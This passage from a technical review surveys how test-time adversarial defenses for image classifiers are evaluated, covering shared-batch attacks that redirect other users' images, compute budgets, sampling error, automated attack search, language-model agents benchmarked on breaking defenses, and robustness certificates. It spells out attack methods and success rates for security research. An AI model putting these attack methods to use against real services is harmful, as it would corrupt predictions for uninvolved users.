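Chen and colleagues also tested a defense that, after receiving a batch, adversarially trains a new network from scratch with fresh random numbers, so the attacker could not predict the resulting network. The attacker developed the attack on ten networks trained in the same way with different random numbers. The defender's network kept 54.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.29% for a static network under AutoAttack.

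This result supports the last-move argument, but not for the reason Wang and colleagues give. The practice networks differed only in their random numbers, so the gain seems to come from the attacker's uncertainty about which network it will face. The defender may have learned nothing useful from the batch. The gain might shrink if the attacker practised on more than ten networks. Few services could train a network for every batch.

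### Rules for batches and streams

Wang and colleagues noted that RobustBench's ban on test-time optimisation disqualifies Dent, and suggested that progress might require a new benchmark with rules for how attacks and defenses may adapt. Published evaluations already differ on most of the choices such rules would have to settle:

| Choice | Examples from published evaluations |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 128 for Dent; 1 for RMC; 512 in Mao and colleagues' code and 50 in its re-evaluation |
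| Batch composition | Images in their natural order; images sorted by label; 1 attacked image with 15 clean ones |
| Inputs the attacker controls | All of them in most tests; 1 of 16 in one test of Dent |
| Sight of other inputs | The whole clean batch in Chen and colleagues' game |
| Memory between batches | Dent resets; RMC keeps its updated weights |
| Order of moves | The attacker commits first and the defender then draws random numbers; in one of RMC's original tests, the attacker saw the model left by the previous input |

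Batch size affects accuracy even without an attack. When Dent computes its normalisation averages from the current batch, its accuracy drops quickly as batches shrink below about ten images. Splitting 10,000 test images into batches of 128 leaves only 16 in the last batch.

The order of the images can matter more than the choice of attack. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed test set, so their attacker can perturb inputs but not choose them. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who collects up to 256 images, perturbs them, sorts them by label and sends them in batches. Against this attacker, Dent+ fell below its static model on all seven networks, by 2.5 to 7.7 points, probably because each batch of 128 contained only about half of the ten classes while Dent+ still pushed the predictions to spread over all ten.

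Croce and colleagues faced a different question about batches with the purifier from Mao and colleagues. The purifier adjusts an image until an auxiliary network represents two altered copies of it similarly to each other and differently from copies of other images. Mao and colleagues' paper is unclear about where these other images come from. In the released code, they are the other attacked images in the same batch.

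Croce and colleagues followed the code and let the attacker alter the whole batch. They cut the batch size from 512 to 50 to save computation. This probably had little effect on transfer attacks, since their results at the smaller size were close to those the designers reported.

They also wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker, to check whether controlling the whole batch gave the attacker an unfair advantage. Under transferred APGD, the defense had beaten its static model by 4.5 points when the comparison images were attacked, but it did not beat the static model when they were hidden. The attacked images therefore seem to have helped the defense in this test, though a fault in the rewritten version could also explain the result. The protocol clearly needs to specify the source of the comparison images.

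### Attacks on other people's inputs

Researchers first developed test-time adaptation to cope with ordinary changes in images, such as blur or bad weather. A service that adapts to all users' inputs together lets an attacker harm predictions on other users' images. In 2023, Tong Wu and colleagues showed that some inputs in a batch could cause errors on others. Their attack, DIA, could lower overall accuracy or push a whole class towards a chosen label.

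*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) proposes a more selective attack that redirects only images carrying a trigger, such as a small patch that the attacker has arranged to appear on an object in the victim's photograph. The attacker has the original model and can submit images to the service, but cannot see other users' inputs, the adapted model or the adaptation method.

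The attacker prepares by simulating batches from its own images. It randomly splits them into mock victims that carry the trigger, helpers that it may perturb by up to 16/255, and bystanders. It then adjusts the helpers so that the model gives the mock victims the target label, while a second loss keeps the predictions for the bystanders close to normal. These two aims conflicted at 99.9% of steps. The average success rate was 37.65% when the losses were added together and 91.03% when the attack took priority.

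On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other corruptions, the attack raised the share of triggered images given the target label from about 3% to between 79% and 96%, depending on the trigger and adaptation method. Discarding uncertain inputs did not stop the attack, because the attacker's images produced more confident predictions than ordinary images. Averaging the model's weights over time reduced the success rate to about 13%, but the attacker could raise it to about 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping the submitted images.

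These results do not directly measure Dent's robustness, because Nguyen and Nguyen attacked Tent, the adaptation method that Dent builds on. Dent differs in that it usually starts from an adversarially trained network and resets between batches. A reset would stop the damage from spreading to later batches but would not protect the other images in the current batch.

Researchers disagree about which of these settings are realistic. DIA's attacker knows the model and the other users' inputs, while three attacks from 2024 and 2025 work without access to other users' data. Nguyen and Nguyen accept that restriction but question the earlier attackers' goals. They argue that a rational attacker gains little from ruining every prediction, and that redirecting a whole class makes the target label suspiciously common. Their attack still requires the attacker's images to share a batch with the victim's,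 and it requires someone to place the trigger.

Whether a batch is likely to mix users depends on the service. Wang and colleagues defended Dent's need for batches partly by pointing out that cloud services group inputs for efficiency. If those groups mix users, the same practice that makes Dent practical also makes shared-batch attacks realistic. They also mention self-driving cars, whose batches could come from one vehicle's cameras, so an attacker would have to alter the scene. A cloud service could avoid the problem by adapting a separate copy of the model for each user, but its batches would be smaller.

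An evaluator who scores only the attacker's images would miss the harm to other users. For shared batches, a protocol would need to measure accuracy separately on the other users' images, with and without the attacker's images in the batch.

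## Computing budgets and the number of test images

The greedy attack on RMC runs the defense again in every round, which is practical only if the defense is fast. Most test-time defenses are slow, so an evaluator with limited computing time has to attack fewer images or attack each one less thoroughly. Either choice affects the published score.

### The cost of one attack

In the 2022 study, Croce and colleagues measured how long each of the nine defenses takes to classify an image, relative to the static model inside it. The last column of this table subtracts the static model's robust accuracy from the defense's re-measured figure:

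| Defense | Time relative to the static model | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | −1.7 points |
| Qian | 4× | +4.9 |
| Anti-Adversaries | 8× | 0.0 |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | −5.5 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | −2.0 |
| Closed-loop control, at 2/255 | 59× | +5.6 |
| ADP | 176× | +33.7 |
| Mao | 407× | −1.0 |
| SOAP | 518× | +3.7 |

The two slowest defenses gained little or nothing. SOAP is the slowest because it tries eleven limits on how much it can change the image, taking five steps for each limit and using two altered copies of the image at every step. That makes 110 forward and backward passes before it classifies the image.

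These ratios depend on the classifier and the hardware as well as the defense. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure raised the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds, a factor of 190. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) reports a factor of only about 50 for DiffPure on a much larger model that answers questions about images, because that model is slow even without the defense.

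An attack has to run the defense many times. With S attack steps, H runs averaged per step under EoT, R restarts and K steps inside the defense, the number of defense steps per image is

$$C = S \times H \times R \times K$$

The attacker has to compute each of these steps forwards and then backwards for the gradient.

ADP, the purifier based on a score network, takes ten steps to clean an image. Croce and colleagues attacked it with ten steps of APGD and averaged 200 runs at each attack step. With one start, that is 10 × 200 × 1 × 10, or 20,000 purification steps per image and 20 million for their 1,000 test images. Ten APGD steps on the bare classifier would need only ten forward and ten backward passes per image. Each of the 200 runs is counted here as a single purification, but ADP averages ten purifications per prediction, so running the complete defense 200 times per attack step would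 take ten times as many purification steps.

The energy-based defense in the MEFA paper takes far more computation to attack. Each purification takes 1,500 steps, and Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps with 20 runs each, for a total of three million purification steps per image. Their full evaluation of this defense took 13 minutes per image, about 29 times as long as retesting a saved image.

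At 13 minutes each, the 510 images would take 4.6 days, which agrees with the reported 4.5 days per experiment. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take three months. Retesting saved images checks the scoring with little compute, but it can't reveal adversarial examples that the original attack missed.

### How evaluators reduce the cost

Attacking fewer images makes the score less precise, but the error can go in either direction and evaluators can calculate its likely size. Using fewer attack steps or averaging fewer runs usually makes the defense look more robust than it is, by an unknown amount. If an evaluator has to save computation, it is therefore safer to cut the number of images.

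A short attack can overstate robust accuracy by several percentage points. Croce and colleagues tested AID-Purifier on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and measured 29.1% robust accuracy. When they increased the attack to 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, it fell to 25.0%. Du and colleagues found that the loss on one example image levelled off after about 20 of 100 steps. This suggests that later steps may sometimes add little, but one image is not enough to justify a general rule.

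With its standard settings, AutoAttack's variant for random defenses needs up to 4,000 forward and backward passes per image. The F3 researchers put the time to run it against DiffPure on their model at 25 hours on an H800, a data-centre graphics processor, and used a shorter attack of 20 steps and ten runs, with a tenth of the standard number of passes.

*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, also tested a diffusion purifier, but the attack could process only 16 images a day on one A100 processor. The study ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images that the defense had initially classified correctly. The defense classified nine of them (14.1%) correctly throughout the attack.

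Some evaluators leave a defense out of the adaptive test. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, proposed a purifier for systems that recognise synthetic speech. It first cleans a recording lightly, then more strongly only if the detector's score changes a lot. They compared it with nine other defenses on 600 synthetic and 600 genuine recordings, using an attacker unaware of the defense.

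For the adaptive test, they reduced the sample to 120 recordings of each kind and used 20 attack steps with eight runs per step. They dropped one of their three detectors and a rival defense called WavePurifier, which needs three diffusion passes per prediction. They expected WavePurifier to behave like DiffPure because the two had similar results in the first test. This inference is risky because DC-4 and DC-4+ also had similar results until the attacker knew about them.

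The smaller sample also affects Kayhan and Yan's main comparison. On one of the two remaining detectors, the sum of the error rates with and without the attack was 14.17% for their method and 15.83% for the best simple transformation. With 120 recordings of each kind, that difference of 1.66 points is about two recordings. On the other detector, a simple transformation did better than their method.

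### How precise a score can be

If an attack leaves a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly classified, the 95% interval extends on either side of p by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Applied to sample sizes in the literature, this gives:

| Images | Robust accuracy | 95% interval | Where this sample size occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | near 50% | ±1 point | RobustBench, CIFAR-10 |
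| 1,000 | near 50% | ±3 points | Most of the 2022 re-evaluation |
| 510 | 42% | ±4 points | Exact gradients against DiffPure |
| 100 | 22% | ±8 points | The same attack on ImageNet |
| 60 | near 50% | ±13 points | Du and colleagues' repeated trials |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images. The formula works poorly for very small samples or for scores near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is a better method. In *Keep It Real*, nine of 64 images survived, which gives a Wilson interval of about 8% to 25%.

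A small sample can still establish a large effect. In the ImageNet test, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, while its designers had reported 40.93%. The interval for the new figure is 14% to 30%, so chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain the whole drop. With a different classifier, they measured 34%, compared with a reported 44.39%. The evidence for a drop is much weaker here, because the interval is 25% to 43%, which ends just below the reported figure, and that figure also has sampling error.

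All these intervals describe uncertainty about how the same attack would do on other images and do not allow for a better attack. SODEF's original evaluation could have used a million images and still produced an inflated figure with a very narrow interval around it.

### Comparing two defenses on the same images

Evaluators often want to know whether a defense is better than another defense or than its own static model. Croce and colleagues tested on 1,000 images and measured robust accuracy of 52.2% for SODEF and 53.9% for its static model. If the two figures came from separate random samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±4.4 points, so sampling error alone could explain the 1.7-point difference.

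When both models face the same images, however, the images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let b be the number that only the static model gets right, and c the number that only SODEF gets right. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval extends on either side by about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If SODEF fails on 17 images that the static model gets right, and the two agree on all the others, the interval for the difference is 1.7 ± 0.8 points, which is good evidence that SODEF is worse under these attacks. If instead the static model alone is right on 117 images and SODEF alone is right on 100, the accuracies are still 53.9% and 52.2%, but the interval is 1.7 ± 2.9 points, so SODEF could be slightly better.

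Readers can't use the published totals to tell these cases apart. They need the result for each image, or at least the values of b and c. This matters for the 2022 study's comparisons with robust static models, where the differences were only a few points.

Lin and colleagues show that a paired analysis is practical even with computationally demanding defenses. They resample their test pages 10,000 times, keeping each page's results for the different defenses together, and compute the interval from the spread of the differences between defenses. They also check their main findings on pages and questions reserved for that purpose, and correct for testing several claims at once.

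### Equal budgets for attacks

Researchers who design attacks face a similar problem, because a new attack may beat an older one only because it uses more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks under a common limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its software counts every pass, including those an attack uses for restarts or for tuning itself, and halts the attack at the limit. It then takes the best adversarial example found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one.

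They also avoid judging attacks at a single perturbation limit. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measure the area under the curve. A strong attack has a small area because accuracy falls quickly. They build a reference curve by taking, for every image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. If A is the area for the attack, A* the area for the reference, ρ the model's accuracy on clean images and ε₀ the size at which the reference curve reaches zero, the attack's optimality is

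$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

For example, if a model has 90% clean accuracy and its reference curve reaches zero at 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, the product ρε₀ is 9. If the area is 3 for the reference and 4 for an attack, the attack's optimality is 5/6, or 83%. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀ scores 0%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over several models to rank the attacks.

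A comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks found that implementations of the same attack sometimes performed very differently. Under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbations. No attack scored 100% on average, which supports the practice of combining several.

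Cinà, Pintor and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that uneven budgets unfairly favour attacks that use more computation. This is a good reason to give attacks equal budgets when ranking them, but someone testing whether a defense is robust should use the strongest attack their computing budget allows.

Equal budgets are also hard to define for test-time defenses. If one run of the whole defense counts as one pass, an attack that averages 20 runs can take 50 steps within the limit of 2,000, but an attack on SOAP would then get several hundred times as much computing time as one on its static model. If every pass through a network inside the defense counts, a defense can look robust just because it is slow. The attack on ADP would exceed the limit during its first step, so ADP would look almost perfectly robust.

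### A static model with the same computation

Croce and colleagues urge researchers to weigh gains in robustness against the computation they require. Their comparison gives the defenses more computation than the static models, each of which runs only once per image. A stricter test would give the static model as much time as the defense, for example by training a larger network or combining the predictions of many networks.

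Even in the more generous comparison, DiffPure is much slower and far less robust than a static network. *CausalDiff* (2024) reports that DiffPure takes 2.22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 200 times the 0.011 seconds for a WideResNet-70-16 on the same type of processor. The WideResNet-70-16 behind SODEF's leaderboard entry has a best known robust accuracy of 66.56% under the usual ℓ∞ limit, while DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 42% when it was attacked with exact gradients.

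Defenders of purification can reply that this network was trained against exactly the kind of perturbation used in the test, whereas DiffPure is meant to handle attacks that are not known in advance. A fair baseline would have to be tested against every kind of perturbation that the purifier is supposed to remove. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, while a purifier adds computation to every prediction. The purifier may therefore need less computation overall if the model makes few predictions, but it would probably need more in a busy service.

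### Slowness as protection

Croce and colleagues suggest that a slow defense could be worthwhile if attacking it takes even more computation than running it. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2024) presents a purifier designed for this purpose. One version runs two linked denoising processes instead of one, so an attacker who wants full gradients has to compute them through both.

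The attacker needs much more computation per image than the defender. With 100 steps and 20 runs per step, an attack runs the defense 2,000 times and computes a gradient each time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and checkpointing adds another forward pass, the attack takes roughly as much computation as 8,000 ordinary predictions.

Adding purification steps doesn't raise the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's, because both grow in proportion to the number of steps, K. The defender also has to purify every input, and most inputs are harmless. If fewer than one input in 8,000 is an attack of this kind, the defender uses more compute on purification than the attackers use on their attacks. Randomness helps the defender more than extra steps do, because it forces the attacker to average over many runs, while the defender may need only one.

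Attackers can also avoid much of the computation. In Du and colleagues' tests, the surrogate process took less than a quarter of the time needed for exact gradients and was only somewhat less effective. Extra steps in the real defense add no computation for an attacker who computes perturbations on a short surrogate. The argument about computing time therefore needs evidence about the fastest attack that works, rather than the most thorough one.

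Evaluators have to run the same slow computations as attackers, so a defense that relies on slowness is also harder to test. Faster purifiers avoid this problem. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes a purifier that cleans an ImageNet photograph in 0.1 seconds. The paper also describes it as deterministic, so an attack wouldn't need to average repeated runs. On the same computing budget, an evaluator could use far more images and attack steps than with DiffPure.

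## Automated attack search and certificates as substitutes for hand-made attacks

A larger computing budget doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know which attack to run. So far, an expert has had to choose and adapt the attack for each defense. To do without the expert, some researchers have let software search for the attack, and others have replaced attacks with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted label.

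### Searching over combinations of known attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses they broke. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same work. They observed that hand-made attacks mostly recombine a limited set of parts, so software can try the combinations.

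Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, chooses from eight basic attacks, including PGD, APGD and Square Attack, and sets their options, such as the number of steps and of EoT runs. It also chooses the loss, and it can change the network to make a surrogate that is easier to attack. The search works as follows:

1. A³ runs APGD on many altered versions of the model. In each version it either removes one layer or applies BPDA to one operation, using the identity or a small network trained to imitate that operation. It keeps the version that yields the best attack.
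2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, using the results of earlier trials to pick later ones.
3. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left.
4. It sets aside the images which that attack breaks, then searches for a second and a third attack on the rest.

A³ computes perturbations on the surrogate but counts a success only if the image also fools the real defense.

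Yao and colleagues tested 24 models on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 or about 8/255. They gave AutoAttack a fair chance by adding BPDA to it and using its variant for random defenses. A³ lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack on ten models and did about as well on the others, usually in less time. These are some of the results:

| Model | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|
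| Five adversarially trained models from RobustBench | 57.14% to 62.80% | 57.16% to 62.79% |
| One of those models with random rotation added | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Defense with a detector (Stutz), three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same defense, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Adversarially trained model (Xiao), usual time limit | 64.91% | 63.56% |
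| The same model, 30 seconds per image and attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |

The first row supports AutoAttack's good record on ordinary networks, since the two tools never differed there by more than 0.08 points. The last two rows show that an automated search can overestimate robustness when it is too short. Under the usual limit of 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, A³ seemed to confirm AutoAttack's figure for Xiao and colleagues' model. A longer search took almost 26 hours and found attacks that removed most of the apparent robustness.

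A³ also came close to some hand-made attacks. It reduced one defense's accuracy to 3.07%, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%. For another defense, Yao and colleagues removed the kind of attack known to work from the search, and A³ still found a substitute that left 2.31% accuracy instead of 0.16%. Either result would be enough to reject the defense. On the defense with a detector, the eight-attack version beat the designers' best attack, which had left 31.6%.

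These results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but they don't carry over to slow purifiers. A single DiffPure prediction, as timed by its designers, would already exceed A³'s usual time limit. Raising the limit would be impractical, because at the 18 minutes per image that Du and colleagues needed for exact gradients, the first 64 trials on 100 images would take 80 days.

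The search is also limited to parts that somebody has already added, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Their list has no equivalent of the averaging over partly purified images that defeated SOAP. Someone would have had to invent that technique first, although A³ could then have tried it on every later defense.

A fixed version of A³ could still produce a leaderboard score for fast defenses, including mildly random ones. The standard deviation across three independent runs was below 0.2 points. A leaderboard would also have to fix the time limit, which would favor slow defenses.

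### Language-model agents as attackers

A language-model agent can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of attack components. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. From more than 600,000 papers, they identified 211 distinct defenses with public code, and they got the code from 46 papers to run. Some of these papers had several defenses or implementations, so the total was 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

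The agent gets the defense's code, a working version of its prediction step, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of those images. An attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

Carlini and colleagues split the job of attacking a defense into four tasks. Of the 51 real defenses, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to accept an image and return class scores in a standard form. It made 22 of those differentiable, found a useful one-step attack on 13, and extended this to a successful PGD attack on 11.

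The agent often got stuck on features that test-time defenses share. It abandoned correct code for some randomized defenses because the outputs didn't match exactly from run to run. Once the prediction step worked, non-differentiable steps stopped it most often. In one case it replaced such a step's gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for an attack. It never found a fix for gradients that existed but pointed in unhelpful directions.

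Success rates were much higher on the simplified defenses:

| Agent | Simplified defenses | Real defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the ICML conference a few months later. Part of the gap comes from old software rather than better defenses. Sixteen of the real defenses used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. No agent broke any of these sixteen in the earlier tests, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version of TensorFlow lacks.

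Published attacks had already broken some of the defenses, and the language models might have seen those attacks in training. This probably didn't inflate the early results much, since giving the agent the attack paper hardly improved its success rate. A more capable model might make better use of such a paper, so a test of current agents would need recent defenses.

No results on this benchmark appear to have been published for models released in 2026, and Carlini's page of run logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% is therefore probably out of date as a measure of what agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such automated research as a minimum requirement for evaluating defenses. Nobody seems to have shown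 that agents can do the same against image purifiers.

Agents are better suited to supplying a leaderboard's "best known" figure than its standard score. Anyone can check the images an agent produces, however it found them, by running the defense on them, with fresh noise if the defense is random. But an agent's failure to break a defense is only weak evidence that the defense is robust. Agents also improve, so a defense tested in 2025 would look better than an equally robust one tested a year later unless the maintainers repeated the old tests. The agent fees for repeating them would be low, since the 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, but attacks on diffusion purifiers would still need far more GPU time.

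### Checking whether an attack has failed

Whoever designs the attack, a high robust accuracy may only mean that it went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic warnings for gradient attacks:

| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | EoT |
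| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the surrogate but not the defense | A loss or surrogate that covers the whole defense |
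| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries. They group it with another coding error, AutoAttack's return of the original image, which spoiled the transfer test of SODEF. Software can fix these errors automatically, but the repairs in the last two rows still need someone who understands the defense.

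Randomness makes several of the indicators harder to interpret. A purifier may mislabel an image once by chance, which would count as a silent success even though the same image would fail to fool the purifier on the next run. The best loss so far can keep improving through lucky draws, so an attack that has stopped making progress may look unfinished. The second indicator would probably flag a random purifier correctly, but it doesn't specify how many EoT runs to use.

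Long loops, by contrast, can produce gradients that are wrong but not zero. The clock error that Kassis and colleagues found in attacks on diffusion purifiers would not trigger the first indicator. The unconstrained test is more promising, since an attacker who may change an image into anything should always succeed. It needs only a few images, so it is practical for slow defenses. However, an attack may pass it and still be far too weak under the real limit. Pintor and colleagues stress that robustness may still be overestimated when no indicator is triggered.

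Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a task that they know has a solution. For a photograph and a limit of 8/255, the test works like this:

1. The evaluator makes many randomly altered copies. Some stay well inside the limit, and others lie exactly on it.
2. The evaluator passes all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer and records the internal features.
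3. A new last layer learns to label the inner copies 0 and the copies on the limit 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, the evaluator skips the photograph.
4. The evaluator runs the original attack on this new classifier. The photograph itself has label 0, so every copy on the limit is a valid adversarial example.

If the attack finds no adversarial examples for the modified defense, it is too weak to support a claim about the original. A random search with about as many tries as the attack measures how hard the task is. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's scores to the original range, because unusually large or small scores can make an attack fail for unrelated reasons.

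The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Stronger attacks that broke the defenses passed the test.

For defenses with a detector, the test has a second version in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one version by accident but is unlikely to pass both. A similar pair of tests could show whether an attack on Test-time Counterattacks accounts for the defense's threshold.

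The test works with any type of attack, which suits defenses that need transfer or label-only attacks, but test-time defenses make it harder to build. A good purifier may remove the differences between the two groups of copies, so evaluators might have to skip many photographs. With a random purifier, a planted example may work on one run and fail on the next. Fixing the noise restores the guarantee, but it also makes the attack's task easier than it would be against the real defense. Anti-Adversaries uses the classifier's own label to change the image, so replacing the last layer would also change the defense. Zimmermann and colleagues expect unusual defenses to need their own version of the test, which an expert would still have to design.

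More recent software has not removed this difficulty. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, describes a quick check for misleading gradients and reports that 92% of the check's warnings on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models were correct. That figure doesn't show how many cases the check missed, and RobustBench excludes most test-time defenses. Talluri concludes that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and random models.

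### How randomised smoothing proves robustness

A certificate avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough, because it covers every perturbation up to a given size. Randomised smoothing produces one in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image many times, each time with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every noisy copy.
3. Output the most common label.
4. Calculate from the votes how large a perturbation would have to be to change that label.

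If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below r can change the result:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, then r is 0.64, somewhat above RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

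The proof works because the noise hides small changes. Noisy copies of the original and of a slightly altered image look so alike that no classifier could reliably tell which image a copy came from. The vote shares for the two images therefore can't differ by much, whichever network classifies them. But strong noise also hides the image's content. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 70.6% to 48.0%.

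Under an ℓ∞ limit, the certified radius shrinks as the number of values in the image grows. Changing all d values by the same small amount gives a change whose ℓ2 size is √d times that amount, so the evaluator has to divide the ℓ2 radius r by √d. The radius of 0.64 becomes about 3/255 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.4/255 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Restoring the proof for a defense that adapts

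The ordinary proof assumes that the defense treats the original and the altered image the same way. Suppose a defense instead chooses its noise level, σ, based on each image. It uses a σ of 0.5 for the original and certifies a radius of 0.64. An attacker then makes a change of size 0.3, which is within that radius, but the defense uses a σ of 0.25 for the altered image. The certificate covers only the vote at 0.5, so it doesn't apply to the new vote. According to Lyu and colleagues, two earlier methods that adapted the noise to each input had this flaw, while a third was sound but could adapt the noise only slightly.

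Lyu and colleagues repair the proof with differential privacy, a theory originally meant to limit how much published results reveal about individual people's data. In their method, every look at the image adds its own noise, and each step may depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. The theory then adds up how much all the looks together reveal about a small change to the image. If the steps use noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the certified radius is

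$$r = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/\sigma_i^2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Two noisy copies of the input, each with a σ of 0.71, count the same toward the certified radius as one copy with a σ of 0.5. Averaging the two copies would also give one copy with a σ of 0.5, so adaptation does not reduce the radius for the same votes.

Their image classifier works from two noisy versions of each image. A network uses the first to produce a mask, which gives every value in the image a weight between 0 and 1. The defense multiplies the original image by this mask and adds fresh noise to make the second version. It then combines the two versions and classifies the result, repeating the whole process for each vote.

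The mask helps against an ℓ∞ attacker because changes to the values it suppresses have little effect. If the mask keeps a quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero, the second look needs half as much noise for the same guarantee. This advantage doesn't apply under an ℓ2 limit, because the attacker can put the whole change into the values the mask keeps.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a σ of 0.5, the method labelled 64.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 63.6% for ordinary smoothing and 64.8% for a fixed mask. These small photographs contain little that a mask could discard, so Lyu and colleagues pasted each one onto a larger, irrelevant background. With backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels and a σ of 1.0, their method scored 56.3%, ordinary smoothing 33.8%, and the best alternative 41.3%. They used only 200 test images, but the small sample can't explain a 15-point lead over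 the best alternative.

CelebA, a dataset of faces, provides a more natural version of the same problem. The classifier has to decide whether the mouth is slightly open, and the mouth's position varies. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defense labels correctly and can also certify at the stated ℓ∞ radius:

| Dataset and σ | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, adaptive | Radius | Certified, ordinary | Certified, adaptive |
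|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 0.25 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 0.5/255 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| CelebA, 0.5 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 1/255 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| CelebA, 1.0 | 83.3% | 91.0% | 2/255 | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 0.3/255 | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 43.6% | 44.5% | 1.3/255 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

The gain is large when most of the image is irrelevant to the question and small on unmodified ImageNet photographs. Lyu and colleagues still prove a gain from adapting at test time, and none of the nine defenses in the 2022 re-evaluation had such a proof.

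### Certified accuracy as a leaderboard score

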